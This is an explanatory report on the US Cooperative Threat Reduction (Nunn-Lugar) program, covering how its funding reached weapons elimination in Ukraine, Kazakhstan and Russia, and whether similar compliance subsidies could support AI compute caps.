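# Cooperative Threat Reduction: how the United States paid to eliminate Soviet strategic weapons, and whether the same could be done for AI compute caps

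## What the Nunn-Lugar program was and how its money reached a missile base

Through the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program, the US Defense Department pays other states to secure and eliminate weapons of mass destruction. Congress started the program in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking apart, and people still call it the Nunn-Lugar program after its Senate sponsors, Sam Nunn of Georgia and Richard Lugar of Indiana. Over the next two decades, most of the money went to work in the former Soviet states, mainly Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In their foreword to an official history, Harahan (2014), *With Courage and Persistence*, Nunn and Lugar credit the program with destroying more than 2,500 missiles, 1,187 missile launchers, 33 submarines and 155 bombers.

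Much of this work also helped carry out an arms treaty. The United States gave its former adversary a compliance subsidy, a payment from one treaty party to another toward the cost of meeting the treaty's obligations. In principle, such a subsidy could also support a compute cap (an agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may hold or use to train AI systems) if some states under the cap needed money to give up their chips.

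### Four states with strategic weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on July 31, 1991. Each side had to reduce its arsenal to no more than 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles, the missiles and heavy bombers that carry warheads. The deadline was seven years after the treaty took effect, which did not happen until December 1994. Under the treaty, eliminating a weapon or launcher meant physically destroying it in a way that removed it from the count.

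By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union, one of the two signatories, no longer existed. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) lists the strategic weapons its collapse left outside Russia. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos, with about 1,240 warheads, and 44 strategic bombers. Kazakhstan had 104 of the very large SS-18 missiles, with 1,040 warheads, and 40 strategic aircraft. Belarus had 81 single-warhead SS-25s on mobile launchers. All three countries promised in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 to give up these weapons.

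Eliminating a missile and its silo takes cranes, cutting tools, incinerators and somewhere to put the liquid fuel, and the new governments had little money for any of it. In October 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, then a Soviet deputy minister, told officials and members of Congress in Washington that just building new storage for the 15,000 warheads due to be dismantled would cost $2 billion. When Secretary of State James Baker visited a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in February 1992, its managers told him the average employee earned $15 a month.

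Poverty did not constrain all four states equally, though. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that American aid appeared crucial to dismantlement in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but that Russia could meet its START I obligations without any. According to Russian officials, Russia had met all of the treaty's three-year limits on delivery vehicles and nearly half of the seven-year ones before the treaty was in force. CTR officials had been telling Congress that Russia needed the aid to comply, but they later conceded that it did not. This matters for additionality, the extent to which a payment causes eliminations that would not otherwise have happened, or not so soon. GAO's finding is strong evidence about 1994, although it relies on Russian figures and predates the ruble's collapse in 1998, after which, by Harahan's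 account, Russia asked for more help.

### The 1991 Act

Nunn visited Moscow at the start of September 1991, days after a failed coup whose plotters had cut President Gorbachev off from his nuclear launch authorization unit. He came home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that its weapons were now a security problem for both countries. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had proposed a $1 billion package of humanitarian aid, and Nunn persuaded him to add money for dismantling weapons. Opposition to aiding the Soviet Union was so strong that Nunn had to withdraw their bill in mid-November.

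Nunn then rebuilt support with Lugar, a Republican. On November 21 he and the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter, whose research group had just finished a study of the Soviet arsenal, briefed 16 senators from both parties over breakfast. Six days later the Senate passed a version by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12. The law allowed up to $400 million for weapons work and another $100 million for moving food and medicine.

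The U.S. Congress, in *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), the law to which the senators had attached their amendment, limited the program to three purposes:

- destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons;
- transporting, storing, disabling and safeguarding weapons in connection with their destruction;
- establishing verifiable safeguards against the proliferation of such weapons.

Members of Congress have argued many times over whether the Nunn-Lugar program was foreign aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a March 2012 survey, traces the dispute to the first Senate debate. Senator Joseph Biden said then that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". Opponents considered the program aid to an adversary and wanted defense money to go to American forces. Some also argued that the money was fungible, so if Washington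 paid to scrap old missiles, Moscow could spend the savings on new ones.

The drafters seem to have had both camps in mind. They required the budget office to count the spending as defense, which supported Biden's reading. But they also told the president to seek repayment where he thought it appropriate, in oil, strategic materials or industrial goods, as if the help were a loan. The main agreement that the United States later signed with Russia has no repayment clause.

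### From the defense budget to the silo

The Soviet 43rd Rocket Army kept missiles at Pervomaysk in Ukraine. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) recounts that Carter, by then a Pentagon official, visited the base four times between 1994 and 1996, and that the program destroyed the base's missiles and silos. American money had to pass through eight stages, some of which overlapped in practice, before it could be spent at such a base.

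For the first two years of the Nunn-Lugar program, Congress provided no new money. It let the president transfer up to $400 million from the Pentagon's operation and maintenance budget or its working capital accounts, but barred him from taking anything the Secretary of Defense judged essential to readiness. For fiscal year 1993, Congress raised the ceiling to $800 million for the two years together. The program did not have its own budget line until fiscal year 1994.

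Next came certification. The president had to certify to Congress that the recipient was "committed to" six things:

- investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons;
- forgoing military modernization beyond legitimate defense needs, and forgoing replacement of the destroyed weapons;
- keeping components from destroyed warheads out of new ones;
- helping the United States verify the destruction;
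- complying with relevant arms control agreements;
- observing human rights, including the protection of minorities.

The second condition directly answered the fungibility argument. The test was weak, however, because a president could find that a government was committed to a goal well before it had reached it. In December 1991 Jack Beard, a Defense Department lawyer, proposed a way for the administration to meet the requirement. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, officials used his approach every year until Congress dropped the conditions under George W. Bush. The repeal came in a 2007 public law, which is cited in an editors' note in the current text of the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991). Presidents also gained a waiver that let them spend without the certification. Refusals to certify were rare, but they stopped payments to Belarus in 1997 and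 new Russian projects in 2002.

Money that had cleared certification still could not enter the country without an umbrella agreement, a government-to-government agreement on liability, tax, customs and audit. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin concluded the Russian one in Washington on June 17, 1992. Its text, the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) (SSD stands for safe, secure dismantlement), runs to only fourteen articles, and most of them protect the payer:

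- Liability: Russia could not sue the United States or its contractors for damage to Russian property or for the injury or death of Russian personnel, except over contracts. It also took responsibility for claims by third parties.
- Tax and customs: Russia could not tax the work, or charge duty on equipment or inspect it on its way in.
- Use: Russia could not hand the goods to anyone else, or use them for another purpose, without written American consent.
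- Audit: American officials could examine how Russia used the goods, on site where possible, and could inspect the records during the agreement and for three years afterward.

The tax article was important because without it, Russia could have collected duty on each shipment, and Congress would have been giving Moscow cash indirectly. American companies probably would not have worked around rocket fuel without the liability article. The United States itself promised very little, since its activities were "subject to availability of appropriated funds".

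The agreement had a seven-year term, and either side could end it with ninety days' notice. The two governments extended it with a protocol in June 1999. A later accord, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), cites that protocol as its legal basis. The agreement expired on June 17, 2013, when a narrower-sounding "bilateral framework" replaced it, according to the White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013).

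Under each umbrella agreement, the parties signed an implementing agreement for each kind of work. It described the activities and their sequence, and set the sum of money and the terms of access. If the two conflicted, the umbrella agreement prevailed. In one implementing agreement, which the Conference on Disarmament circulated in 1992, the Pentagon disclaimed any responsibility for whether the goods worked or the recipient used them properly, though the United States kept the right to check on them.

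Harahan describes a program built from the beginning to answer specific requests from recipient countries. This sometimes had odd results. Russia asked for kits to make 115 railcars safer for carrying warheads, but removed the fire suppression equipment from the list because it made the cars too heavy. American analysts thought the kits would meet Russia's dismantlement needs but leave its warhead transport below Western safety standards.

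After receiving a request, the Defense Department had to notify Congress at least 15 days before obligating money (making a binding commitment to spend it). The notice had to include the account the money would come from and what it would buy. The Pentagon then awarded contracts under American procurement law. Congress wanted the work to use American technology and technicians "to the extent feasible", and many contracts went to American firms, although a Ukrainian company won the contract to design a plant in Ukraine for neutralizing missile fuel.

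The assistance came as equipment, services and contracted work. GAO reported that the Defense Department gave no funds directly to the former Soviet states. The department planned to send Russia cranes, bulldozers, welding and hydraulic tools, plasma cutters, incinerators and containers for liquid fuel. Aid in kind is a good guard against theft, because equipment is harder to embezzle than cash. But it does almost nothing to stop the recipient from shifting its own money to other uses. CTR officials acknowledged that Russia already had similar equipment, and a defense ministry that receives a crane it would otherwise have bought can spend the savings on something else.

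The last stage was auditing how recipients used the aid. By the summer of 1994 the Pentagon had not begun these audits and had only just approved a plan for them. In another report titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), GAO found that the Pentagon's first required account of its audits left out the condition of the equipment. Its lists of deliveries were also inaccurate and, by the time of publication in May 1995, about four months out of date.

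### Why so little moved in 1992 and 1993

A program with so many stages was bound to start slowly, but this one started more slowly than almost anyone in Congress had expected. In July 1992 GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reported that a lack of funds had not been a problem and that most of the $400 million had not yet been assigned to projects. The following March Joseph Kelley, a GAO director, told the Senate that the Pentagon had obligated about $20 million in 1992, and had delivered 250 surplus armored blankets for protecting warheads in transit and six sets of emergency access equipment. It planned 22 projects worth $303 million, none of which was for destroying a missile, a bomber or a silo, according to the list in Kelley (1993), *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*.

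Russia's attitude explains part of that list. Its officials insisted that they neither needed nor wanted Americans involved in taking warheads apart, and the Pentagon agreed that only people with access to the secret designs could do it safely. That left transport and storage, which were easier to agree on. By March 1993 the administration had made delivery vehicles its top priority, but it then had to negotiate the agreements, and two of the four umbrella agreements were not yet in place.

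The table gives Budjeryn and colleagues' dates for these agreements and GAO's figures for how much the Pentagon planned to spend on eliminating delivery vehicles and how much it had paid out by June 1994.

| Recipient | Umbrella agreement | First agreement on eliminating delivery vehicles | Planned | Paid out by June 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | June 17, 1992 | August 23, 1993 | $130 million | $60,000 |
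| Belarus | October 22, 1992 | None (its missiles were to go back to Russia) | – | – |
| Ukraine | October 25, 1993 | December 5, 1993 | $185 million | $30,000 |
| Kazakhstan | December 13, 1993 | December 13, 1993 (the same document) | $70 million | $0 |

Two and a half years after the Act, the program had paid out about $90,000 toward the purpose for which it later became famous. Across all projects, the Pentagon had obligated $223 million of a planned $969 million and disbursed about $50 million. The $90,000 figure somewhat understates the work done by then. At Ukraine's urgent request, the Pentagon had already delivered cranes, all-terrain vehicles, fuel and tools, which Ukrainian crews used in returning warheads to Russia. GAO warned in 1996 that the program's financial reports lagged behind the work.

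Both sides contributed to the delays. Ukraine took nearly a year to sign its agreement on dismantlement, which held up $135 million. The Russian parliament delayed a center for employing weapons scientists for almost two years. Surplus American railcars were hard to adapt to Russian railways, so engineers spent two years developing conversion kits instead. The Congressional Research Service also cites mistrust, Russian secrecy, and the time the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department needed to agree with one another.

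One cause was entirely American. Congress at first gave the program only permission to transfer money from other Pentagon accounts, so officials had to find the money themselves, and the permission lasted two years. At the end of fiscal year 1993 they lost access to $212 million of the original $400 million because they had not transferred it in time. For 1993 they had projects worth $310 million and again struggled to find the funds. In March 1994 they had only $278 million available to spend of the $800 million Congress had nominally allowed.

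The program sped up once the agreements were in place and it had its own appropriation. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by June 1995 the Pentagon had doubled its obligations and tripled its spending in eleven months, and had written its first comprehensive multiyear plan. Before then, officials had requested $400 million a year largely because they believed Congress would accept that amount.

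### How much money there was

The Congressional Research Service lists what Congress authorized for CTR in each year. The amounts run from $300 million in fiscal year 1996, when a new Republican majority in the House tried to cut the program to $200 million, up to $522.5 million in 2011. They add up to $8.79 billion for fiscal years 1992 to 2012. (The label on the table's total line gives the years as 1992 to 2010, but the sum includes 2011 and 2012.)

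Authorization sets an upper limit on funding, and the program received less than that limit. The yearly authorizations for fiscal years 1992 to 1999 add up to about $3.09 billion, but GAO (1999) reported that Congress had provided a little more than $2.7 billion over the same period. The transfer authority that lapsed in 1993 probably accounts for much of the difference.

Some sources put the cost of Nunn-Lugar higher, at more than $13 billion. That figure is the total Congress had appropriated by 2012 to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State for all their threat reduction and nonproliferation work in the former Soviet Union. Energy and State took over several projects from the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, including the security of nuclear materials and the science centers. Their budgets grew from there, but that later money is not strictly CTR money.

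Only part of the $8.79 billion went toward destroying delivery vehicles. In 1993 the U.S. Congress allowed spending on environmental restoration at former bases and on housing for officers who lost their posts when their missiles were removed, but a later Congress banned both. As of September 1996, destroying delivery vehicles accounted for 45 percent of the funds the Pentagon had told Congress it planned to spend. By fiscal year 2004 the largest item was a plant for destroying Russian chemical weapons, at $200.3 million. Funding for eliminating strategic arms in Russia had fallen to $57.6 million, about an eighth of that year's authorization.

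## Ukraine and Kazakhstan: payment as part of giving up an inherited arsenal

Between fiscal years 1993 and 2011, Congress provided $590.8 million for eliminating strategic arms in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only Russia received more. Kazakhstan received $64.6 million, all of it in fiscal years 1994 to 1996, and Belarus received $3.3 million.

Russia was going to remain a nuclear power regardless, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had to decide whether to become one. The Clinton administration later credited American aid with giving the three governments an incentive to hand over their weapons. Ukraine is the best test of that claim because it held out longest and asked for the most.

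### What Ukraine had and what it wanted in return

Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, counts 130 SS-19 missiles in Ukraine in *The Trilateral Process* (2011). They carried six warheads each and were in silos near Pervomaysk and Khmelnitskiy. Another 46 silos near Pervomaysk held newer SS-24 missiles with ten warheads each. Two air bases had 19 Tu-160 and 25 Tu-95 bombers, which carried nuclear cruise missiles. Altogether Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined.

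Ukraine's parliament had renounced nuclear weapons in July 1990, before independence, largely because of the Chornobyl reactor disaster four years earlier. The Lisbon Protocol then turned the renunciation into an obligation. But the government did not intend to give up the arsenal for nothing, and Pifer lists four questions it wanted answered:

- Who would guarantee Ukraine's borders once the weapons were gone?
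- How would Ukraine get the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which could be diluted into reactor fuel?
- Who would pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers while the economy was collapsing?
- How, where and under what conditions would the elimination take place?

The third question arose partly from Russia's position on ownership. Russia insisted that the warheads were Russian, but came to accept that the missiles, bombers and silos belonged to Ukraine. This suited both countries, because Ukraine wanted recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union and Russia would not have to pay to destroy what Ukraine owned.

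Foreign Minister Anatoliy Zlenko put the cost of what Ukraine wanted at more than $2.5 billion. His estimate included dismantling equipment, apartments for discharged officers, cleanup of the missile sites and plants to convert rocket fuel. James Goodby, the chief American negotiator, dismissed the figure and reminded the Ukrainians that the United States had pledged $175 million. The eventual $590.8 million was more than three times that pledge and a little under a quarter of Zlenko's estimate.

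### The bargain of January 1994

The $175 million offer dated back to late 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*, which describes it as perhaps optimistic because the Ukrainian government went on to claim ownership of the warheads. In April 1993, 162 Ukrainian politicians signed a statement setting 13 preconditions for ratifying START I, including foreign aid for dismantlement, security assurances, and compensation for the nuclear material.

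Russia tried to settle the matter on its own in September 1993, at a summit in Massandra, near Yalta. Ukraine owed more than $2.5 billion for Russian oil and gas. A week before the meeting, the Russian gas company Gazprom cut deliveries by a quarter, and the Russian defense minister threatened to stop them. President Yeltsin offered to forgive up to $2.5 billion of the debt and to supply reactor fuel made from the warheads' uranium. In exchange, Ukraine would hand over all its warheads within 24 months and give up its claim to the Black Sea Fleet. President Kravchuk accepted, but the deal collapsed almost at once because of the outcry in Ukraine.

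The United States then joined the talks. On January 14, 1994, Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's power plants and, as Harahan reports, forgive up to $2.5 billion of oil and gas debt. Russia and the United States said they were prepared to give Ukraine security assurances, and Clinton promised it a "minimum" of $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid. The United States also put up $60 million to cover Russia's initial costs of moving and dismantling the warheads.

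The parliament ratified START I without conditions in February, but narrowly refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which Ukraine would formally become a state without nuclear weapons. It agreed to join in November, on condition that the nuclear powers put their assurances in writing. Ukraine joined the NPT on December 5, 1994, in Budapest, where the United States, Russia and Britain signed the assurances. START I came into force the same day.

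The table lists the promises of aid alongside Ukraine's own steps. The 1992 entry comes from the Arms Control Association, and the others come mainly from Harahan.

| Date | Promise of aid | What Ukraine did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1992 | US promises $175 million for dismantlement | Government claims ownership of the warheads |
| July 1993 | Defense ministers sign a memorandum for $175 million | Parliament votes 226 to 15 that the weapons are Ukrainian property |
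| October–November 1993 | Umbrella agreement; US says it will seek another $155 million in economic aid | Cabinet approves a plan for eliminating the weapons in stages |
| January 1994 | Clinton restates $175 million as a minimum | Kravchuk signs the Trilateral Statement |
| March 1994 | US raises funds for strategic arms elimination from $135 million to $185 million and adds up to $40 million for converting defense industry, including housing | Early warhead trains leave for Russia |
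| November 1994 | Fourteen countries and the European Union pledge $234 million | Parliament approves the NPT the next day, 301 to 1 |
| April 1995 | Total US commitments reach $297 million | Crews continue to remove SS-19s from their silos |

The United States delivered far less aid than it had promised. In the autumn of 1994 Defense Minister Valery Shmarov complained in public that American help "practically has not started" and that Ukraine was paying for almost everything itself. He valued the equipment received so far at $4 million to $5 million. Gloria Duffy, who coordinated the program at the Pentagon, replied that it had obligated more than $100 million, but she put spending in Ukraine that year at only about $4 million. Meanwhile the 43rd Rocket Army had shipped 675 warheads to Russia, more than three times the 200 that the Trilateral Statement required in its first ten months.

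### Emptying the SS-19 silos

Ukraine's cabinet, not the Pentagon, decided to eliminate the SS-19s first. At each silo, the rocket army's crews followed an eight-day routine. They removed the missile's warheads on the first day and spent the next three draining its toxic liquid propellants. After two days of removing sensitive equipment from the silo, they lifted the missile out with a crane. On the last day, they drained the remaining fuel and drove the missile to the main base. The crews emptied 80 silos in 1994 and 1995 and the other 50 over the next three years.

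The Ukrainian government paid the soldiers' salaries and, in 1995 at least, the cost of these operations. American money went mostly to equipment and to processing the missiles afterward. It bought cranes, plasma cutters, excavators and 60 storage tanks for the fuel. It also paid for a processing plant at Dnipropetrovsk, which an American firm, Morris-Knudsen, built under a $27 million contract and opened in July 1996. The Soviet Union had put all its plants of this kind in Russia, so Ukraine could not have finished disposing of the missiles at home without a new one. Propellant had soaked into the missiles' skin, so workers had to clean them with high-pressure steam before cutting and shredding them. They also recovered gold, silver and platinum.

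At first the Pentagon bought equipment piece by piece, and this went badly. Ukrainian officers came to Washington with pictures from catalogues, and American purchasing staff asked them how many drill bits they wanted and in what sizes. John Connell, who managed the program, recalled that the officers had no way to specify this. Some of the equipment then sat in a Crimean port for weeks or months because no American was there to sign for it.

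In November 1994 Shmarov told Defense Secretary William Perry that Ukraine could not afford to eliminate its missiles and bombers under START I without more American help. Perry suggested hiring an "integrating contractor", a large American firm that would run the whole job and employ Ukrainian companies as subcontractors. By December the two sides had agreed on the principles for choosing one. Ukraine's proposal covered 130 missiles, 130 silos and 13 command posts, all to be eliminated within the seven years START I allowed. Ukrainian firms would do any work involving secret equipment, and the United States would pay them for it.

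This meant the United States was paying contractors to eliminate specific silos, rather than paying for equipment such as cranes that could stand idle or be used on other jobs. The program later expanded to the SS-24 silos and the bombers. Its work included blowing up the silos, cutting up aircraft and restoring the land. A further $38.2 million went to eliminating supporting facilities such as fuel depots, warhead stores and installations at bomber bases. Ukraine's last launcher under START I, an SS-24 silo, was eliminated by the end of 2001.

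### Housing for the officers

Ukrainian law required the state to house retiring officers, and the rocket army could not close its bases until the state had done so. In March 1994 the army had about 6,000 officers and warrant officers. The government said it could house 3,500 of them, which left about 2,500 without housing.

Perry visited Pervomaysk that month and promised $20 million for housing, which he presented as part of a program to convert defense factories to civilian work. In June the Pentagon awarded a $10 million contract to Bill Harbert International, an American maker of prefabricated homes, which built 300 houses in Pervomaysk with a Ukrainian firm that had once made parts for Soviet warships. A second contract, for $16 million, covered 195 apartments in Khmelnitskiy. Two of the firms working on the apartments had designed and built missile silos.

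The two contracts provided for 495 homes, about a fifth of the number the government said it lacked. Each house cost roughly $33,000 and each apartment roughly $82,000.

Housing is probably the clearest case in Ukraine of money removing an obstacle to elimination, because without it the officers could stay and the bases could not legally close. It was also the easiest part of the program to attack as foreign aid. When Congress banned the housing, which an American defense secretary had personally promised the Ukrainians, the program lost a way to close bases.

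### The SS-24s and their solid-fuel motors

Ukraine treated its SS-24s differently from the start. Ukrainian industry had designed and built them, and they were newer than the SS-19s. In June 1993 Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister and later president, argued that Ukraine should take operational control of all 46. In 1994, according to Harahan, the government put off its decision to eliminate them until it could judge whether Russia and the United States would keep their commitments. When American negotiators asked about the missiles that December, the Ukrainian delegation declined to discuss them.

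Holding back the best missiles was a sensible precaution for a recipient that had so far received mostly promises. It also gave the United States a reason to speed up deliveries.

The SS-24s were also technically difficult to eliminate because they used solid fuel. Liquid propellant can be drained into a tank, but solid propellant is a hard mass bonded to the motor casing. It has to be burned or washed out, or the loaded motor has to be stored safely. The United States and Ukraine worked on a method for years without agreeing on one. By fiscal year 2006, the Pentagon had stopped asking Congress to fund the project and planned to finish its existing work with money left from earlier years.

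They eventually settled on a division of the costs. The United States paid for the safe storage of 160 motors. Ukraine financed, built and was to operate its own plant for washing out the propellant with water, and the United States bought the empty casings. Congress authorized $6.4 million for the American share in fiscal year 2009 and $6.8 million in each of the next two years. (The Congressional Research Service also says at one point that Russia was building the plant, but this contradicts the rest of its account and is probably a mistake.)

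Buying empty casings has an advantage for the buyer, who pays nothing until the propellant is removed. Storage payments, by contrast, continue for as long as the motors are stored, and the United States was still making them a decade after Ukraine's last silo was eliminated. The delay in disposing of the motors did not leave Ukraine with nuclear weapons, because its warheads had left in 1996.

### Selling bombers and missiles to Russia

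Pifer reports that in the late 1990s Russia acquired some of Ukraine's SS-19s and strategic bombers, usually by writing down Ukrainian debt. Ukraine counted these weapons as "eliminated" because they had left its territory, although nobody had destroyed them.

Selling a bomber to Russia could be better for Ukraine than accepting American aid. CTR paid for cutting up the bomber but not for the bomber itself, while Russia gave Ukraine relief from a debt it was struggling to pay. A payer who covers only the cost of destruction is at a disadvantage when the equipment still works and someone else wants it. For the United States, the result of a sale was mixed, because the bomber no longer made Ukraine a potential nuclear power but could stay in service in the Russian force that Washington was also paying to shrink.

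### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, took a position similar to Ukraine's for a few months in early 1992, and Russian officials thought he might try to keep some of the country's 104 SS-18s and 40 bombers. By May he again favored non-nuclear status. Kazakhstan ratified START I that July and joined the NPT in February 1994.

START I made the settlement with Russia easier. The treaty required the former Soviet side to eliminate 154 of its 308 SS-18 silos. Destroying the 104 in Kazakhstan would cover about two-thirds of that cut, so Russia could take back the missiles and lose silos it could not have used anyway. Russia had moved all 40 bombers to its own bases by the end of 1994, along with 44 of the missiles. The remaining work in Kazakhstan was mainly demolition, and the $64.6 million went toward that. This comes to roughly $620,000 per silo, though the appropriation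 may have covered other work. CTR spent another $44.5 million in the country on securing nuclear material and eliminating facilities, including a former chemical weapons plant.

The timing makes it hard to argue that American payments persuaded Kazakhstan to give up its arsenal. Kazakhstan ratified START I seventeen months before it had an umbrella agreement with the United States. By June 1994, when it had already joined the NPT, the Pentagon had paid nothing to eliminate Kazakhstan's delivery vehicles. Expectations of aid may have had some influence, but the payments themselves mostly affected whether and how soon the empty silos were destroyed.

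### Did the money buy Ukraine's decision?

Ukraine had strong reasons to give up the weapons even if nobody paid. Soon after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army spent a day reviewing with foreign and defense ministry officials what keeping a nuclear force would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, which for many would end by the late 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and did not produce tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's explosive power but decays over time. Keeping the force would certainly cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and would seriously damage relations with the West. The government never mentioned this review in public, and Pifer suspects that it did not want to weaken its bargaining position.

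The weapons were also deteriorating. In June 1993, before the memorandum on American aid, the rocket army's commander, General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, ordered two regiments of SS-19s off alert because parts in the warheads had passed their operational life. One depot at Pervomaysk held 240 warheads, about five times its normal capacity. When Kravchuk asked parliament to ratify START I in early 1994, he argued that Ukraine could no longer maintain the force and that the warheads had to leave before they became too dangerous to move. His defense minister warned of a catastrophe that could be worse than Chornobyl. Some of this was meant to win over a reluctant parliament, but Mikhtyuk had been reporting the same problems for months.

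The American offer of $175 million was small compared with the other sums involved. Keeping the force would have cost at least ten times as much, and Russia's debt relief alone was worth up to fourteen times as much. Harahan gives an estimate of $1 billion for the nuclear material in the warheads. Nuclear plants produced 40 to 50 percent of Ukraine's electricity. Volodymyr Horbulin, Kuchma's national security adviser, later said that the country would have had serious energy problems without the fuel from Russia, but he made no comparable claim about the dismantling equipment.

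The United States also applied pressure. In March 1992 Kravchuk suspended the transfer of tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons to Russia, and Secretary of State James Baker hinted in public that American aid depended on keeping such commitments. Transfers resumed within about a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. In January 1994, when Kravchuk's ministers tried to reopen the Trilateral Statement during Clinton's stop at Kyiv airport, Clinton told Kravchuk that backing out would badly damage relations with both Washington and Moscow. Kravchuk, visibly shaken according to Clinton's adviser Strobe Talbott, promised to stick to the agreement.

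At Massandra, Russia offered debt relief and reactor fuel and threatened to cut off gas, yet the agreement collapsed. The agreement that held four months later had much the same financial terms from Russia but added American participation, security assurances and dismantling aid. This suggests that Ukraine needed something Russia alone could not give. The comparison is rough, however, and does not show that Ukraine needed more money, because the aid came in the same package as the assurances and a better relationship with the West. Massandra had also required Ukraine to give up its claim to the fleet, which was a separate cause of anger.

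Pifer lists "the value of money in easing solutions" as only one of several reasons the talks succeeded, along with presidential deadlines and an understanding of what each side needed. Harahan gives money somewhat more weight, writing that the three delegations overcame their differences mainly because they had already settled the amounts of American aid and Russian debt relief. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can be ready to give up its weapons for other reasons and still refuse to sign if it cannot pay to eliminate them.

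Offers of money may also have led Ukraine to ask for more in return for the weapons. Pifer thinks Washington's early fixation on the warheads probably made them look more valuable to some Ukrainians as a bargaining chip. The parliament voted in 1993 to claim ownership of the weapons, months after the first offer of aid, which fits this view, but fear of Russia would explain the vote just as well.

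The evidence that American money mattered is much stronger for the destruction of the delivery vehicles than for the removal of the warheads. Ukraine's plan assumed foreign help, and its defense minister told Perry in March 1994 that the country would destroy its missiles and silos on START I's terms if the United States supplied the equipment and funds. On the delivery vehicles, the evidence agrees with GAO's finding that American aid appeared crucial. Without the aid, Ukraine would probably still have sent the warheads to Russia, as it did in 1994 while almost no aid was arriving. But it would have had trouble eliminating 176 silos by the end of 2001, and it might have sold more of the missiles and bombers.

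Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, written for the twentieth anniversary of the Trilateral Statement, judged that Ukraine had satisfied its main demands on assurances, compensation and aid. Shmarov, who had complained in 1994, said about ten years after the signing that the United States had delivered what it promised. The judgment about the assurances no longer held after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In February 2022, days before the full-scale Russian invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky told a security conference in Munich that his country had given up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal and had no security in return. He was complaining about the promises signed in Budapest, which no amount of dismantling aid could have fulfilled.

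## Russia: submarines, missiles and silos destroyed under contract

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress provided $1,745.9 million for eliminating strategic arms in Russia between fiscal years 1993 and 2012, about three times what it provided for Ukraine. The Russian figure includes some money for Ukraine because in 2012 the Pentagon merged the two countries' funding into a single $63.2 million request.

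Russia did not need to be persuaded to accept the cuts, because it had already taken on START I's limits and many of the weapons were near the end of their working lives. The navy, for instance, planned to meet its share by retiring 29 submarines, with 484 missiles, whose service life would run out by 1999.

GAO concluded in 1994 that Russia could make its reductions without American aid, but Russia's finances kept getting worse. Nikolai Shumkov, the official in charge of eliminations, later told Harahan that at one point the budget had "absolutely no money" for them.

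### Cranes for shipyards that could not pay their workers

When the Soviet Union signed START I, its navy had 248 nuclear-powered submarines, 62 of which carried ballistic missiles. Budget cuts then forced the Russian navy to retire submarines much faster than anyone could scrap them. By late 1993 it had taken 90 out of service, and most sat at their bases with little maintenance and with reactor fuel still on board.

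Moscow expected the work to pay for itself. A Delta I-class submarine would yield an estimated 2,300 tons of scrap, including stainless steel, titanium alloy, copper and lead, and a Yankee-class submarine 3,600 tons. In 1992 the government assigned the first nine submarines to three shipyards, Zvezdochka on the White Sea, Nerpa on the Kola Peninsula and Zvezda near Vladivostok, and let the yards form joint ventures with commercial firms. It also promised new dry docks and equipment for unloading reactor fuel, but never provided them.

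The first American aid fitted this plan because Russia would do the work and the United States would supply tools. In the spring of 1993 Jim Reid, an Air Force colonel who helped run CTR, told Shumkov that Congress would pay only for eliminating submarine-launched missiles and their launchers, which ruled out the navy's many attack submarines. Between September 1994 and 1996, the Pentagon sent the three yards cranes with magnetic lifting gear, cutting tools, excavators, cable choppers and guillotine balers, which cut and compress scrap. It also paid for maintenance, because arctic weather was hard on the machines.

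The results were poor. By October 1996, when Defense Secretary Perry toured Zvezdochka with Senators Nunn and Lugar, the yards had worked on four submarines covered by START I but had finished none. They had eliminated 64 missile launchers, and still had to deal with 492 submarine missiles by the end of 2001 to meet Russia's obligations.

A shipyard that was given a crane still had to find money for wages and electricity. Thousands of workers at the northern yards went unpaid. The navy's Northern Fleet asked for 600 billion rubles in 1994 and received less than 35 percent of it. In September 1995 the local power company cut off power to one of the fleet's bases over $4.5 million in unpaid bills.

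Similar equipment worked better on land. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated Russia's land-based missiles, ran their own elimination program with Rosobshchemash, a state enterprise that had built and installed many of the missiles. Russia paid for the program, and the United States supplied cranes, bulldozers, plasma cutters and power saws. Between 1994 and 1997 Russian firms eliminated 431 strategic missiles, and workers at Engels Air Base cut up 20 Tu-95 bombers.

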